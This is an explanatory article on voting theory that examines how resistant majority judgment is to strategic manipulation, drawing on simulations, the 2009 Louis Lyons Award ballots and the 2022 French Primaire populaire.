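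An example shows why a large coalition can manipulate the median. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer A to B, and the other 45 give B a 5 and A a 0. The lower middle grade is the 51st highest. For B, this is the sixth-highest grade from A's supporters, and for A it is the fifth-lowest grade from those same voters. If six of A's supporters honestly grade B Good and five others honestly grade A Acceptable, B wins.

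Under score voting, the same 45 voters would give B a lead of 225 points. A's 55 supporters could overcome that lead only if they graded A more than four points higher than B on average. Majority judgment resists a coalition of this size better than score voting does, but it no longer offers much protection. If only 30% of B's supporters exaggerated, as in Balinski and Laraki's second test, the medians would move much less.

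The manipulation is also easy to carry out. Under majority judgment, members of a coalition can do no better than to give their candidate the top grade and all the others the bottom grade. They need to agree on a candidate, but they can all cast the same ballot.

Still, the simulations probably overstate the danger in a real election. They assume that every potential member joins the coalition and that the winner's supporters do not respond. When a voter gave two films the same number of stars, the simulations assigned a preference at random, so voters who were nearly indifferent could join a coalition. The American elections are an even weaker guide to majority judgment because voters ranked the candidates instead of grading them. The simulations had to convert the rankings into grades, and they stretched each voter's grades over the whole scale.

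Other simulations gave similar results for majority judgment's rivals. Durand's doctoral thesis, *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, used both artificial electorates and real ballots, and found Borda's rule, score voting and approval voting particularly manipulable and instant-runoff voting very resistant. Green-Armytage generated elections in three different ways and measured how often no group of voters could gain by misreporting their preferences. Instant-runoff voting did best, and Borda's rule, score voting and approval voting were among the worst.

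### Why the rates vary so much between studies

Durand's 2026 model helps explain why the same rule can look resistant to strategic voting in one study and vulnerable in another. Each simulated voter adopts a shared ranking of the candidates with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Each rule has a threshold for θ. In very large electorates, a coalition can almost always change the winner when θ is below the threshold, and almost never when θ is above it.

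With *m* candidates, the threshold is (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) for plurality rule and (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3) for a two-round run-off. With four candidates, the thresholds are 20% and about 6%. If 10% of voters adopt the shared ranking and the rest choose at random, plurality rule is almost always manipulable and the run-off almost never is. With ten candidates, the thresholds rise to about 29% and 15%, so both rules would be manipulable at the same 10%.

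Small differences in how much voters agree, or in how many candidates stand, can therefore move a rule from one extreme to the other. Durand finds that the model predicts the order of most ranked rules well on both real datasets, even though the rates differ greatly between the datasets. Because the model uses only rankings, it gives no threshold for majority judgment, whose result also depends on how generously voters grade.

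### A prize with real grades

Balinski and Laraki publish every ballot from the 2009 Louis Lyons Award, a journalism prize, as evidence of how people grade when the result counts. Nineteen Nieman Fellows, journalists spending a year at Harvard, graded five nominees on seven levels from Absolutely Outstanding to Neutral.

No judge used only the two ends of the scale, and 60 of the 95 grades fell between them. All 12 Neutral grades came from four judges. One of them graded a single nominee Outstanding and the other four Neutral. This could be a tactical vote, but an unmarked nominee also counted as Neutral, so the judge may have had no opinion of the others.

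Eleven of the nineteen judges graded the winner Absolutely Outstanding. If the ballots were honest, no group of judges who preferred another nominee could have changed the winner. Only those eleven could have lowered the winner's majority grade, and none of them preferred anyone else. Supporters of a rival also could not have raised that rival's majority grade to the top grade.

Strategic grading could not have changed the winner under score voting either. With the grades worth 6 down to 0 points, the winner led the nearest rival by 98 points to 78, and the four judges who preferred that rival could have closed only 15 points of the 20-point gap. The award shows that a real jury will use middle grades, but the result was too clear to test either method's resistance to manipulation.

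### The 2022 Primaire populaire

A much larger election took place in January 2022, when French activists organized the Primaire populaire, an online primary to choose a single left-wing candidate for president. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reported that about 467,000 people registered and 392,738 voted. They graded seven candidates on five levels. The former justice minister Christiane Taubira won, ahead of the Green Yannick Jadot and Jean-Luc Mélenchon of the radical left:

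| | Very Good | Good | Fairly Good | Acceptable | Insufficient | Majority grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taubira | 49.4% | 18.0% | 11.7% | 7.9% | 13.0% | Good+ |
| Jadot | 21.6% | 23.1% | 20.6% | 15.5% | 19.2% | Fairly Good+ |
| Mélenchon | 20.5% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 29.2% | Fairly Good− |

The vote bound only the candidates who accepted it. Jadot and Mélenchon were on the ballot against their will, and the rival contestants refused to recognize the result, according to The Irish Times' *‘Popular primary’ does nothing to mitigate shambles on French left*. Taubira withdrew in March with only 181 of the 500 endorsements she needed to stand, and the organizers then backed Mélenchon. Voters may have doubted from the start that the result would matter, which would have weakened any incentive to grade strategically. The organizers also had no reliable way to stop people from registering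 several times with different email addresses.

Only 40.8% of voters gave Jadot a top or bottom grade, so at least 59% used one of the three middle grades for at least one candidate. Across all seven candidates, about half the grades were middle grades. Taubira, the favourite, received a top or bottom grade from 62% of voters, more than any other candidate. Some of these voters may have been exaggerating to help or stop her, but strong feelings about the best-known active candidate would produce the same figures.

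Jadot's supporters could not have defeated Taubira just by marking her down. Only voters who graded her Good or Very Good could have lowered her majority grade, and those who gave her Very Good, the top grade, could not have graded Jadot higher. If all 18% who graded her Good had preferred Jadot and switched to Insufficient, her majority grade would have fallen to Fairly Good, the same as his. She would still have won the tie-break, since 49.4% would have graded her above Fairly Good, against 44.7% for him.

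For Jadot to win, his supporters would also have had to raise his grades. The published totals do not show how many could have done this, because they do not pair the grades each voter gave the two candidates. If the grades are scored from 4 down to 0, Taubira also had a large lead in points, with 283 per hundred voters to Jadot's 212. Her victory is therefore weak evidence that majority judgment resists exaggeration better than score voting.

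The missing ballots also leave open the more basic question of whether most voters preferred Taubira to Jadot and to Mélenchon. Renard (2023), in *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire ? (I)*, uses close estimates of the grade totals to construct a hypothetical electorate in which 54% of voters preferred Jadot to Taubira, and another in which 51% preferred Mélenchon to her. The real voters may well have preferred Taubira.

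The same question arises for the Paris participatory budget, which in 2021 gave €75 million to 65 projects. Renard recommends that organizers publish anonymized ballots or commission an independent analysis, so that voters can check whether a majority preferred another option. Published ballots would also let researchers see whether supporters of closely matched projects give rival projects the lowest grade.
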